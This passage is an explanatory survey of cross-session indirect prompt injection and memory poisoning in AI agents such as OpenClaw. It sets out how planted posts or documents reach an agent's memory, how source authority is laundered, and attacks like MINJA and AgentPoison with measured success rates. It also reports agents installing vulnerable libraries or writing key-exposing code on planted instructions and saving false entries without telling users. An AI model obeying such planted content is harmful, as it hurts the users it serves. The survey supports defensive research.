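# Cross-session indirect injection: how content an AI agent reads online can enter its memory and shape what it does later

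## How can something an agent read last week affect what it does today?

Cross-session indirect injection is a security problem for AI agents that keep notes. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, reading mail, editing files or running commands. Some agents have persistent memory, meaning files or records that outlast a conversation. If such an agent saves text from a public page to its memory, that text can affect its work in a later conversation, even for a user who never saw the page.

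Suppose a developer's agent browses a forum in the background on a Monday. One post recommends a particular version of a login library and calls it ready for production. The agent saves a line about it in its notes. On Thursday the developer asks which version to install, and the agent recommends that one, which has a known security hole. Nobody broke into the developer's machine, and the post contained no command to the agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) open *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* with nearly the same story, but with an email that seems to come from a colleague in place of the forum post. They then test a forum version on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

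### Context and sessions

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while people use it, so any other information it uses must be in the text sent with each call. This text is the context, and the software around the model, known as the harness, assembles it for each call. In OpenClaw, according to Zhang and colleagues, the context holds the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the conversation so far, tool outputs and material from the agent's own files. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

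When an agent reads a forum post, the harness copies the post into the context as tool output. The post normally stays there for later calls to the model, a few lines away from the user's own messages.

A session is one continuous run of an agent with its own working context. It ends with a reset or a new conversation, and the next session starts without the old messages. An older page of OpenClaw's documentation lists a daily reset at 4:00 a.m. as the default. OpenClaw's *Session management* describes the current default, which has no automatic reset, so a session continues until the user types a command to start a new one or turns on a daily or idle reset. By default, direct messages from all of a user's channels also go into one shared session.

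Under current defaults, a post the agent read last Monday may still be part of its running session today, even without persistent memory. The effect is cross-session only if a session has ended in between, so to measure it, researchers have to reset the agent before asking the test question.

A context also has a maximum size, the context window, which developers count in tokens (short words or pieces of words). When a session approaches the limit, OpenClaw has a model summarise the older turns and continues with the summary and the recent turns, which it keeps as they are. It calls this compaction. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full transcript stays on disk, and only what the model receives on the next turn changes. The summarising model doesn't receive the full transcript, because the harness first cuts long tool results to 2,000 characters, keeping the beginning and the end.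 A single forum post would often reach the summarising model intact, but a feed of twenty posts that arrived as one tool result would lose its middle.

### Kinds of persistent memory

Persistent memory is whatever the system keeps after a session ends and can load in a later one. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two arrangements by which component writes to memory. In ChatGPT, the model itself calls a memory tool during the conversation. With Mem0, a memory system that developers can attach to an assistant, a separate manager observes the exchange and selects what to keep, and the assistant writes nothing. Because the manager works asynchronously, the assistant has already taken in the outside text by the time anything checks what should go into memory.

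Systems also differ in what they store and how they retrieve it. The simplest form of memory is a notes file, which the harness loads in full into the model's context at the start of every session, even if parts of it are irrelevant to the day's task. The file has to stay fairly small because it takes up context on every call.

Other systems extract single facts from a conversation and store each one separately, often many of them, to be found by similarity search. An embedding model converts each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a new request comes in, the system converts that as well and loads the entries that lie closest to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors *a* and *b* is

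sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures only relatedness, so a false sentence about a library version can score as high as a true one against a question about that library.

Session summaries are a third form, in which a model writes a short account of what happened and a later session loads or searches it. Some agents also keep full transcripts of past runs, or logs of the steps they took, and look up a similar case when a new task comes in. A transcript can preserve the original wording exactly, while a summary rewords it.

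Most products mix these forms. Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents separates a searchable conversation history from "context memory", persistent notes that go into the system prompt. OpenClaw uses some version of all four forms and stores its notes as readable text on the owner's disk, which makes it convenient for tracing a claim from the forum to the answer.

### OpenClaw's memory files

According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what is saved to disk, and "there is no hidden state". OpenClaw stores these memories in plain-text Markdown files that a person can open and edit.

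Zhang and colleagues worked with the version of January 24, 2026, which loaded a set of files into the system prompt at the start of each session, including SOUL.md (the agent's persona), USER.md (facts about the owner), MEMORY.md (long-term knowledge) and HEARTBEAT.md. The agent could change these files with its ordinary file-editing tools, so a sentence it copied from a forum into MEMORY.md would appear in the next session's system prompt, alongside the owner's standing instructions.

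In the current design, USER.md holds preferences, MEMORY.md holds durable facts and decisions, and a dated file for each day holds running notes, including session summaries. When the user starts a new session, the harness loads USER.md, MEMORY.md, and the notes for today and yesterday. Older daily notes stay on disk, where the agent can find them with a search that combines vector similarity and keyword matching. If the owner turns on indexing of past sessions, the same search can return passages from old transcripts.

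The line about the login library would have a fairly definite career under these rules. Say the agent writes it into Monday's notes. A session that starts on Tuesday gets it automatically. One that starts on Thursday doesn't, but a question about which version of the library to install is just the kind of query that would bring it up in a search. There is another way for it to last. A scheduled background process, which OpenClaw calls dreaming, goes through recent notes and moves some of them into MEMORY.md, favouring entries that the agent has recalled often and for varied queries. An entry that makes it there loads in every session from then on. (Current releases also check where an entry came from before they promote it, a safeguard against exactly this sort of thing.)

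Notes get into the files in several ways. The user may ask the agent to save what it has learned, or the agent may decide to write something down. The harness can also trigger a memory flush automatically. When the context is filling up, shortly before compaction, the harness runs a turn that the user doesn't see and prompts the agent to save anything important from the conversation. In the January version this depended on the configuration, but it is now on by default.

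### The heartbeat

The agent in the example was reading the forum during a heartbeat, a scheduled run in which an OpenClaw agent checks mail, feeds or pending tasks without a request from the user. An older page of OpenClaw's documentation lists the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. At each interval, the harness sent the agent a standard prompt, as a user message, telling it to read and follow its checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed attention, the agent replied with a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness discarded.

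By default, all of this happened in the main session, which also held the agent's conversation with its owner. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this had a practical reason, since an agent that is supposed to tell its owner about important news needs to know what they have been discussing. But it also meant that whatever the agent read during a heartbeat entered the context from which it later answered its owner. The chat window hid the heartbeat prompts and the routine acknowledgements. The transcript could still contain them, but few owners read transcripts.

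An owner could run each heartbeat in a fresh session. The documentation presented this mainly as a way to save money, since it cut a run from roughly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. It would also have kept the forum post out of the user's conversation, but the other route, through the shared memory files, would have stayed open because an agent in a separate session can still write to them.

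OpenClaw has changed since Zhang and colleagues made their measurements. In February 2026 a contributor proposed removing heartbeat turns from the session transcript if they ended in a bare acknowledgement. Zhang and colleagues reply that the agent would still be processing outside content in the same context as the user's requests. More recently the project replaced the separate heartbeat feature with ordinary scheduled jobs, but the default arrangement is much the same. First-time setup now creates a job called a "proactive check", which according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* normally runs every 30 minutes and uses the agent's main conversation.

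This is not unique to OpenClaw. Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, has a heartbeat command that sends a recurring prompt into the current conversation, where the agent has the full context. Hermes's scheduled jobs, by contrast, each run in a fresh, isolated session, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

### Moltbook

Much of the research on what agents pick up from one another concerns Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on January 28, 2026, and Meta bought that March. According to DW, agents post in topic channels, or "submolts", on anything from automating a phone to their owners' habits, while humans may only watch. Within days of the launch, however, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) noted that some people seemed to be posing as bots. Many of the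 agents run on OpenClaw, and they read, post and vote through a programming interface. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts*, in Science News Explores, reports more than 2.6 million registered bots, most of them just lurking. Lurkers matter here as much as posters, since an agent can pick something up just by reading.

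### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is the attempt to steer a language model with text that it treats as instructions. It is possible because the model receives everything in its context as one stream of text. A harness can label the parts, and developers train models to respect the labels, but this only makes models more likely to respect them and is far from a guarantee.

In direct injection, the attacker writes to the model as a user, for instance by typing a request designed to override its rules into a company's support chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker puts text into outside material, such as a web page, email, shared document or code repository, and an agent reads it while doing a task for somebody else. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023, and Pulipaka and colleagues credit them for it. When an assistant has no persistent memory,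 the harm, such as leaked data or an unsafe action, typically stays within the session in which the model reads the text.

Persistent memory removes that limit. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that gets an assistant to record that the user likes a particular brand of drink, which then biases later conversations about shopping. Their attacker can't see or write to the user's memory and takes no part in the later conversation. This kind of attack is called cross-session indirect injection. It is a form of memory poisoning, which covers harmful content that enters an agent's memory by any route, including direct conversation.

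The term "prompt injection" has no settled meaning in borderline cases. Zhang and colleagues say their case involves none, because the email or post makes a claim and gives no orders. The documents that Pulipaka and colleagues build contain orders for whatever part of the system writes the memory. If indirect injection means any attempt to steer an agent through outside content, a false recommendation planted on a forum also counts. A forum user's honest mistake would not, though it could reach the agent's memory the same way and leave the same note. The difference between orders and claims matters most for defence, because a filter that looks for commands can detect the orders in a malicious document but not a post that merely recommends the wrong version of a library.

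## What are the stages between reading and acting?

Monday's forum post can affect the developer's answer on Thursday only if the agent reads it, some component writes a version of it to memory, a later session loads that version, and the model relies on it. A failure at any of these stages ends the attack. Researchers have formalised the path in two main ways, one starting from what the agent reads in the background and the other from what its memory stores.

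### Two models of the path

Zhang and colleagues divide the path into Exposure, Memory and Behavior. Exposure covers the content an agent meets during a heartbeat and the signs of credibility around it, such as the author's role on the forum and whether the comments agree. Memory covers what remains of that content in the running session's context or in the durable notes. Behavior is the effect on a later task for the user.

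Pulipaka and colleagues begin with a user who gives an assistant a document, and they describe the memory in two equations. The first covers the session in which the assistant reads the document:

*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

*M* is the set of entries in persistent memory before the session. *U* is the input, which consists of the user's question *q* and any outside content *d* that comes with it. The memory writer *W* takes the input and the existing entries and returns new entries, or none. The symbol ∪ means that the system adds these to the old ones, and *M′* is the resulting memory. The second equation covers a later session:

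*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

The retrieval mechanism *R* uses the new request, *U′*, to select entries from *M′*. The language model *G* receives the request and the selected entries and produces the output *y*, which can be a reply or an action. The document *d* is no longer an input, so it can influence *y* only through *M′*. For the attack to work, *W* has to write the attacker's entry, *R* has to select it, and *G* has to act on it as the attacker wanted.

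The two models fit together fairly easily. Exposure is the arrival of *d* in the input, which Pulipaka and colleagues assume. Memory splits into *W* and *R*, and Behavior corresponds to *G*. Zhang and colleagues could treat memory as a single stage because their version of OpenClaw loaded MEMORY.md in full, so retrieval could not fail for an entry in that file. A system that searches its memory needs a separate retrieval stage.

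The first equation only adds entries, while real systems also merge, rewrite and delete them. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a four-stage model: injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. Persistence means that the content survives the end of the session, and incorporation means that a later session loads it. An entry can stay on disk for months, but it has no effect on what the agent does until it is loaded into context.

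### Reading and writing

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' model can't see the agent's files or prompts, and can only put posts where the agent is likely to look. The owner chooses which sources the agent checks, the forum's ranking determines which posts are near the top, and the harness may cut a long result before the model receives it. An attacker can use email to reach a chosen person's agent, but that person may also open the email and get suspicious. A forum post reaches whichever agents happen to browse the forum, and few of their owners will look at the feed.

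Next, the memory writer has to produce an entry that keeps the attacker's meaning. Pulipaka and colleagues don't count a write as successful if the assistant saves something else from the same page. An assistant with a memory tool decides what to save. In OpenClaw, the user often triggers the write by asking the agent to save what it learned that day, without knowing that some of it came from a forum post. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the planted claims reached the notes only after a request like this.

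A separate memory manager adds a second point where the attack can fail. The assistant first has to repeat the planted content in its reply, and the manager then has to select it for storage. Pulipaka and colleagues found that changing only the manager's model changed the write rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

Failed writes look different depending on how the content arrives. When Pulipaka and colleagues hid instructions in documents, most models that saved nothing answered the user's question and ignored the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, and often told the user that it had found an injection attempt. Xie and colleagues gave their agent the planted content as a request, and 71.3% of the failed writes were open refusals. This is probably because a model can ignore a line in a document more easily than a request addressed to it.

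### Retrieval and use

Once the entry is in memory, the attacker has to wait for a session that loads it. If a search index chooses what to load, the entry has to be closer to the new request than most other entries are. An index set to return the *k* closest entries returns *k* of them however poor the match, so a large *k* lets in entries that have little to do with the request. Some systems instead have a second model read the stored entries and pick the useful ones. That model rejects more of the irrelevant entries, but a false entry on the right topic may still pass. The agent may also never search its memory, which accounted for 79.4% of the loading failures in Xie and colleagues' tests.

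Finally, the model has to rely on the entry. It may not do so if the new request or its training contradicts the entry, or if a web search turns up a security advisory. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted entries worked best when they resembled ordinary background for the task, such as a preference or a constraint, because the model could follow them and still appear to be helping with the request. In Xie and colleagues' tests, false facts succeeded far more often than planted preferences, which had to compete with the agent's existing criteria for the choice.

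An agent can give a wrong answer in the later session even when memory didn't cause it. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with claims from the users themselves. They ran 1,600 tasks on OpenClaw and Hermes with sixteen models, and wiped the conversation between a first chat and a follow-up. The follow-up answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it, and in 35.6% of runs in which it hadn't. Nothing carried over in the second group, so without this comparison, researchers would blame memory for errors that the model makes even without it. Memory may not explain the whole gap between the two figures, because the agents chose which claims to save and may have favoured those they would have accepted anyway.

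### How a claim loses its source

When the agent reads the post on Monday, its context shows who wrote the text and that it came from a forum. The agent might save only the claim that a certain version is ready for production. On Thursday that claim appears in the notes next to the developer's own decisions, and the agent passes it on as something it knows. Zhang and colleagues call this source laundering and compare it to source monitoring failure in people, who can remember a claim correctly and still be wrong about where they got it. If the agent had searched the web on Thursday instead, it would probably have given the developer a link to check.

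According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the damage is that later components can no longer tell whether a claim is outside data, a user preference, the model's own inference or an authorised rule. The content of the claim may still be intact.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact or preference directly. In the other, the same claim came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third-party report in a tool's output or a suggestion by the assistant. The researchers tested seven models on both histories, using seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories gave the claim more authority than its source justified,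 for instance by recording somebody else's report that the user lives in Seattle as a plain fact about the user. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of these claims.

On average, the writers kept 61.5% of the claims that users had made and 26.0% of the others, so the source affected what they saved. But roughly two thirds of the claims they kept from other sources ended up with too much authority. When Zhan and colleagues told the writers to keep the claim, 55.8% of the claims from other sources gained authority. Adding an instruction to preserve who said it, how firmly, and whether the user agreed reduced this to 9.9%. They ran these tests in a common interface, so the figures apply to the memory systems' instructions and not the finished products.

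They also tested what happens afterwards by giving models one of the bare entries and a task that needed it. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the source didn't permit it and in 49.4% of cases where the user really had made the statement. The entries had the same wording, so the models had no way to tell the two cases apart. Leaving the source in the entry's text lowered the 50.3% only to 40.5%.

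Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, report a more extreme result. They used six small open models and a prompt that asked for helpful notes without tracking how far to trust each source. In one group of tests, at least 95.8% of the notes presented outside content as the user's own history or usual workflow, or as something the user had confirmed. The smaller models and the careless prompt probably explain much of the difference from Zhan and colleagues' figures. Xu and colleagues propose a rule for any system that summarises:

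auth(*c*) ≤ min auth(*oᵢ*)

Here *c* is a claim in a memory entry, the *oᵢ* are the observations that support it, and auth is the level of authority the system assigns to a claim or observation. A claim can have no more authority than its least authoritative support, so when a note combines a remark by the user with a forum post, the part from the forum doesn't gain the user's authority. The rule allows an exception if the platform itself has recorded the user's confirmation of that particular action. The rule concerns permission rather than truth, so a forum post can be accurate without authorizing an agent to spend the user's money.

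Summaries can also overstate what users themselves said. In 38.8% of Mao and colleagues' runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it.

Ordinary software can also lose the source. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that rebuilt each entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields when it merged entries. This silently dropped any record of origin that wasn't on the list, including a tag that another team relied on. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that the summaries which keep a long session going are harder to protect than persistent memory. A developer can add a check where a memory manager chooses what to store, but a compaction summary has to process the whole context and loses the distinctions between sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that every memory write carry its source, time and supporting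 evidence, because a later check would otherwise have only the wording to work with.

### Combining the probabilities

Pulipaka and colleagues define the rates for the three stages so that they multiply exactly. The write rate is the share of exposures that produce the attacker's entry. The retrieval rate counts only cases with a successful write, and the use rate only cases in which retrieval also worked. The intermediate counts cancel:

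(written / all) × (retrieved / written) × (used / retrieved) = used / all

This holds whether or not the stages are independent, as long as all three rates come from the same cases. Pulipaka and colleagues' totals for similarity search are estimates because the use rate comes from a different retrieval method.

A conditional rate can be misleading by itself. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on the planted entry every time the entry had passed both earlier stages, but that happened in only 3 of 100 cases. Two models can also have similar overall attack success rates but be vulnerable at different stages. In Xie and colleagues' online-shopping tests, GLM-5.1 stored the planted content in only 37.0% of attempts but acted on it every time it loaded. Llama-3.1-8B stored it in 96.3% of attempts but acted on it in only 39.6% of the cases in which it loaded. The attack success rates over all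 attempts were fairly close, at 34.6% for GLM-5.1 and 28.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

An invented example shows what happens over several tasks. Suppose the write rate is 0.4, the retrieval rate 0.9 and the use rate 0.6. For one exposure and one later task, the chance of an effect is

0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216.

Now suppose the user brings ten relevant tasks. The agent doesn't read the post again, so the write happens once or not at all. If the entry is in memory, each task has a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of showing an effect and a chance of 0.46 of escaping it. If the outcomes are independent once the entry is in memory, the chance of at least one effect is

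0.4 × (1 − 0.46¹⁰) ≈ 0.40.

The figure already reaches 0.36 after three tasks. It can never pass 0.4, however many tasks follow, because in the other 60% of cases there is nothing to retrieve. Halving the write rate therefore reduces the risk over many tasks more than halving the use rate does. Either change cuts the risk for a single task to 0.108, but after ten tasks the risk is 0.20 with the halved write rate and 0.38 with the halved use rate.

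The cap applies to a single exposure. If an agent reads the same claim three times, with an independent 0.4 chance of writing it down each time, the claim has a 0.784 chance of ending up in memory.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. With a second model doing the retrieval, Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted entries were retrieved at least 90% of the time when the later request was close to their topic and less than 20% of the time when it wasn't. The use rate also fell sharply for distant requests. An attack will therefore tend to have the same outcome across ten tasks on one subject. In the extreme case, an entry works on all ten tasks or on none, and the risk over ten tasks is the same 0.216 as for one. As long as each task alone carries a risk of 0.216, the true risk over ten is between 0.216 and 0.4.

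The tasks can also affect one another. A user who notices the first bad recommendation may delete the note. If nobody notices, the agent may record its choice in a new note, which later searches may also find.

### Names for the attack

The names in the literature stress different stages. Zhang and colleagues' "silent memory pollution" puts the weight on exposure and the write. The pollution is silent because the owner doesn't see the agent read the post. In Pulipaka and colleagues' "sleeper memory poisoning", the stress is on the write and on the wait that follows, when the entry lies dormant until a suitable request brings it up. (Psychologists use "sleeper effect" for something else, a message that keeps its influence after people have forgotten that its source was unreliable.)

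Xie and colleagues use "cross-session stored prompt injection" for the whole path and treat loading as a separate stage. They model it on stored cross-site scripting, an attack in which malicious code sits in a website's database until a visitor's browser runs it. Their category also includes text that an attacker types in as a user, so it is broader than cross-session indirect injection, which arrives only through outside content. *MemHarmBench* (2026) uses "cross-session prompt injection" for malicious instructions that an agent picks up from outside sources and retains. Zhan and colleagues' "authority collapse" and Xu and colleagues' "memory provenance laundering" both describe what goes wrong when an agent writes to memory, and authority collapse can happen without an attacker.

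Some memory poisoning attacks skip the early stages. In AgentPoison, an attack described in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, the attacker places malicious examples directly in a searchable store and tests whether a chosen query retrieves them. The resulting success rate doesn't measure whether an agent would write the malicious content to memory itself, so it can't be compared directly with the success rate of an attack that starts from a web page.

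## How does this differ from injecting the agent directly, or within one session?

The bad advice about the login library could reach the developer's agent in three ways. Someone could type it into the chat as a user. Or the developer could ask on Monday which version to install, and the agent could find the forum post while searching and immediately install the version it recommends. Or, as in the original example, the agent could read the post on Monday, make a note, and give the bad advice on Thursday. The advice may be worded the same each time, but it carries different authority and gives the developer a different chance to notice it.

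| | Direct injection | Indirect injection within one session | Cross-session indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the words | Someone in the position of a user | The author of a page, email or file | The same outside author, though the memory writer often rewords them |
| What authority they carry | The user's | That of outside material | At first that of outside material, later that of the agent's own notes |
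| What the owner can see | The message, if it is in the owner's own chat | The reply, and sometimes the source | Often neither the reading nor the memory write |
| When the effect comes | Usually in the same session | In the same session | In one or more later sessions |
| How far one text reaches | One conversation, or everyone who shares the agent's memory | Every agent that reads it | Every agent that reads and saves it, for as long as the entry lasts |

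Xie and colleagues treat where the text comes from and whether its effect outlasts the session as separate questions. That makes four combinations, and the table leaves out direct injection that lasts. This combination matters a good deal when many people share one memory, but hardly at all when an agent has a single owner, because the only person who can normally type to that agent is the one who would be harmed.

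### Authority and visibility

Developers train models to favour the system prompt and the user over tool output. This gives a direct attacker an advantage, while the model weighs text from a web page against the user's current request. A cross-session attack has to overcome that disadvantage only once, when the agent saves the text to memory. After that, the model reads the text from memory, which it has more reason to trust than a web page.

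In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied these two steps in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both agents read standing instructions and project notes from text files in the user's workspace. In early trials, the researchers could not easily get outside content to make the agents rewrite those files. They then put harmful instructions directly into the files and gave the agents ordinary tasks, ten times for each combination of model and attack. One instruction was to install an old version of a library with known security holes. Claude Haiku 4.5 installed it in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in nine and GPT-5.5 in eight. GPT-5.2 never did, but in one case it copied the instruction into the file that loads automatically and told the user to run the installation.

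Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed a planted instruction to write code that exposes a private key, but Haiku 4.5 followed it in eight of ten runs. When the researchers repeated this attack on Haiku after an unrelated session, it complied in 60% of runs on the first task and 100% on the second, because it found its own earlier code in the project and treated it as a precedent. Opus 4.7 recognised and ignored a planted rule about recommending a credit card, but it usually left the rule in the file and asked the user whether to delete it, so a weaker model might obey the rule in a later session. These rates are rough because each comes from only ten runs, and they don't show which kind of file models are most likely to obey, because each attack used a different file.

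The attacks also differ in what the user can see. In a conversation, the user can read the agent's messages but usually not its tool calls, and a heartbeat may produce no message. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a memory attack as successful only if the agent saves the false entry, gives the user no sign of it, and later acts on it. An immediate attack has fewer ways to fail because it only needs the agent to act. But the user is more likely to be looking when it happens, and the page that caused it is still nearby in the transcript.

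### Timing and reach

Delay also changes which text works best. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) chained office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into long sequences, with one task per session. They attached the planted text once, to a tool result in the first session, then checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's aim in that session and in each later one. The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems.

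Plain planted text worked more often per task when the agent had just read it. It succeeded in 21% to 25% of first sessions, depending on the memory system, and in 8% to 21% of later tasks. But a run has only one first session and may have dozens of later ones, so with three of the five systems, the attack was more likely to succeed at least once in a later session than in the first. For a system called A-MEM, the chances were 45.7% for later sessions and 25.3% for the first.

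Yang and colleagues then had another model revise the text to increase its later effect. The share of later tasks affected rose with every memory system, to as much as 46%, while the immediate effect fell with three. With Graphiti, which stores memories as a network of entities and relations, the revised text worked in the first session in only 4.3% of runs, but in at least one later session in 30.1%. The text would have seemed nearly harmless in a security test that covered only the session in which the agent read it. Yang and colleagues' tests favoured the attacker in one respect, since the agent never had to choose to save the text. The software passed a record of every session, including tool results, to the memory system.

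A direct attacker needs access to each conversation or to a memory that several people share, but an indirect attacker needs neither. *AgentSys* (2026) describes how an attacker can place text on many pages and compromise agents without ever interacting with them. Text that an agent saves to memory can also affect its later tasks. Those tasks may have nothing to do with the original site, so permissions tied to that site would not cover them. Indirect attackers have less control, however, because someone who posts on a forum can't know which agents will read the post, what they will save, or what their owners will ask next.

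### Reflected and stored attacks on websites

Web security has long made a similar distinction between two forms of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs code in a visitor's browser as though it came from a website the visitor trusts. In the reflected form, a web application immediately returns user input, for instance in an error message, according to *Types of XSS* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. Typically the attacker sends the victim a link containing the code, and the site sends the code straight back to the victim's browser. In the stored form, the site keeps the input until a victim retrieves it. OWASP's *Types of Cross-Site Scripting* lists message forums, visitor logs and comment fields as examples of where the input may be stored.

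Gadgil and colleagues liken ordinary indirect injection to reflected cross-site scripting, and injection through memory to the stored form. The comparison fits the timing, since the harm can occur long after the attacker has left. It also fits the way trust is exploited. The browser runs the code because a trusted site delivered it, much as the agent relies on a note because it came from its own memory.

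Other parts of the analogy fit less well. A browser runs a stored script exactly as written whenever the page loads, whereas a memory writer may reword or omit a sentence, and a model that reads it may not follow it. Web developers can also convert the characters that mark code so that the browser displays them as text. No such conversion exists for a language model, because an ordinary sentence can influence it without special characters. The word "stored" is also ambiguous, since a malicious forum post is already stored on the forum before any agent reads it. In this analogy, "stored" refers to the agent's memory.

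Xie and colleagues base their definition of cross-session stored prompt injection on this analogy. An attack qualifies if its influence persists, loads in a later session and changes the agent's behaviour there as the attacker wanted, even if the original wording doesn't survive. They also compare the attack to taint propagation, the movement of untrusted data through a program towards a sensitive operation. This comparison illustrates better than stored scripts do how a claim can pass from a page into a note, from the note into a project file, and from there into a command.

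They tested the idea with 486 cases on an agent modelled on OpenClaw, in simulated shopping, travel and finance tasks. Averaged over five models, the agent wrote the planted content to persistent state in 77.4% of attempts. Once the content was written, a later session loaded it 86.3% of the time, and once it was loaded, the agent acted on it 64.6% of the time. Overall, 41.9% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B in travel to 73.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in finance. On average, attempts to plant false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences.

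Content that the agent saved in files that always load reached every later session, while content that it had to search for reached only about half. Xie and colleagues also ran four open-source filters for harmful or injected text. The best of them, PIGuard, flagged 14.8% of cases in the first session and 36.2% of those it saw again in the later one. Two of the others caught 0.4% in the later session.

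The 41.9% is good evidence that an influence can outlast a session. But the agent received the planted content as a request, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often content from a web page would influence later sessions.

### Planting memories by asking questions

The MINJA attack is the clearest case of a direct injection that lasts. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has only an ordinary user's access. The agents in the study store past questions with the reasoning that answered them, and when a new question arrives, they retrieve the most similar records to use as worked examples.

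The attacker asks a series of questions that lead the agent to produce and store misleading examples. In a later search, these examples look like normal questions, but their reasoning substitutes one thing for another, such as answering a question about one patient with another patient's records. When a different user asks about the first patient, the agent finds the examples and imitates them. The attack uses no outside page, and the victim's question is ordinary.

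The attack can harm other people only if the agent uses one memory for all its users. Dong and colleagues say this design is common, and that an attacker could take over someone's account where memories are separate. But account theft is a much stronger assumption, and requiring it removes much of what makes the attack interesting.

The tests covered a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a question-answering agent, mostly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions led the agent to produce the intended malicious reasoning. After the attack, the agent gave the wrong reasoning for 76.8% of the victim's test questions. That share varied by set-up, from an average of 57.0% for patient records in the hospital database MIMIC-III to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

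The other users in these experiments asked 30 or 50 questions, but none concerned the patient or product under attack, so the memory held little accurate material to counter the malicious examples. In a separate test, when the researchers raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 98.9% to 97.8% for the shopping agent.

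*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the attack on a medical records agent with and without correct memories already stored. When the memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the agent started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates dropped to about 7% and zero. Llama still accepted nearly all the malicious records, but followed the correct examples when it answered.

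The protection weakened when the agent retrieved more records, because a longer list includes poorer matches. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack worked in 6% of trials when the agent retrieved three records per question and in 38% when it retrieved ten. With Llama, the rate rose from zero to 27%.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records, but this goes some way beyond their evidence from one pair of patients, one question and 50 variants of the attack text. Their agent also measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This favours correct records about the patient over malicious ones that also mention a second patient's number. Dong and colleagues used embeddings, which compare meaning, so the drop might be smaller in their set-up.

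The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with injected tool results. After they filled the memory with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation, all five systems retrieved the planted text less often. But competition from other memories helps only when the system retrieves a selection of them, not when it loads a notes file in full.

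*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that skips the step in which the agent writes the malicious content to memory, but requires much more of the attacker. It assumes that the attacker can add records to the agent's memory or knowledge base, and that the user's later request contains a trigger phrase the attacker chose. The attacker optimises the phrase so that requests containing it have vectors close to those of the malicious records and far from those of normal requests. In tests on driving, question-answering and medical agents, the attack retrieved the malicious records in 82% of cases and produced the attacker's full intended effect in 63%, with malicious records making up less than 0.1% of the store.

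How realistic this attack is depends on who can write to the store. Chen and colleagues point to knowledge bases that take in Wikipedia, where anybody can edit a page. An agent's private notes are harder for an outsider to change. In either case, the trigger phrase must also appear in the user's question, and a stranger can't normally put it there. MINJA needs neither write access nor a trigger, and an attacker who plants a forum post doesn't even need an account on the victim's system.

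### From an external note to a finished document

*MemHarmBench* comes closest to running the same test on direct and indirect injection. In one example, about an expense report, the records list one company as the recipient of a reimbursement, but an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company in future summaries. The agent saves this instruction as a rule. The researchers then remove the note and start a new session, in which the user asks for a routine summary. The agent writes an otherwise proper summary that names the wrong company as the recipient.

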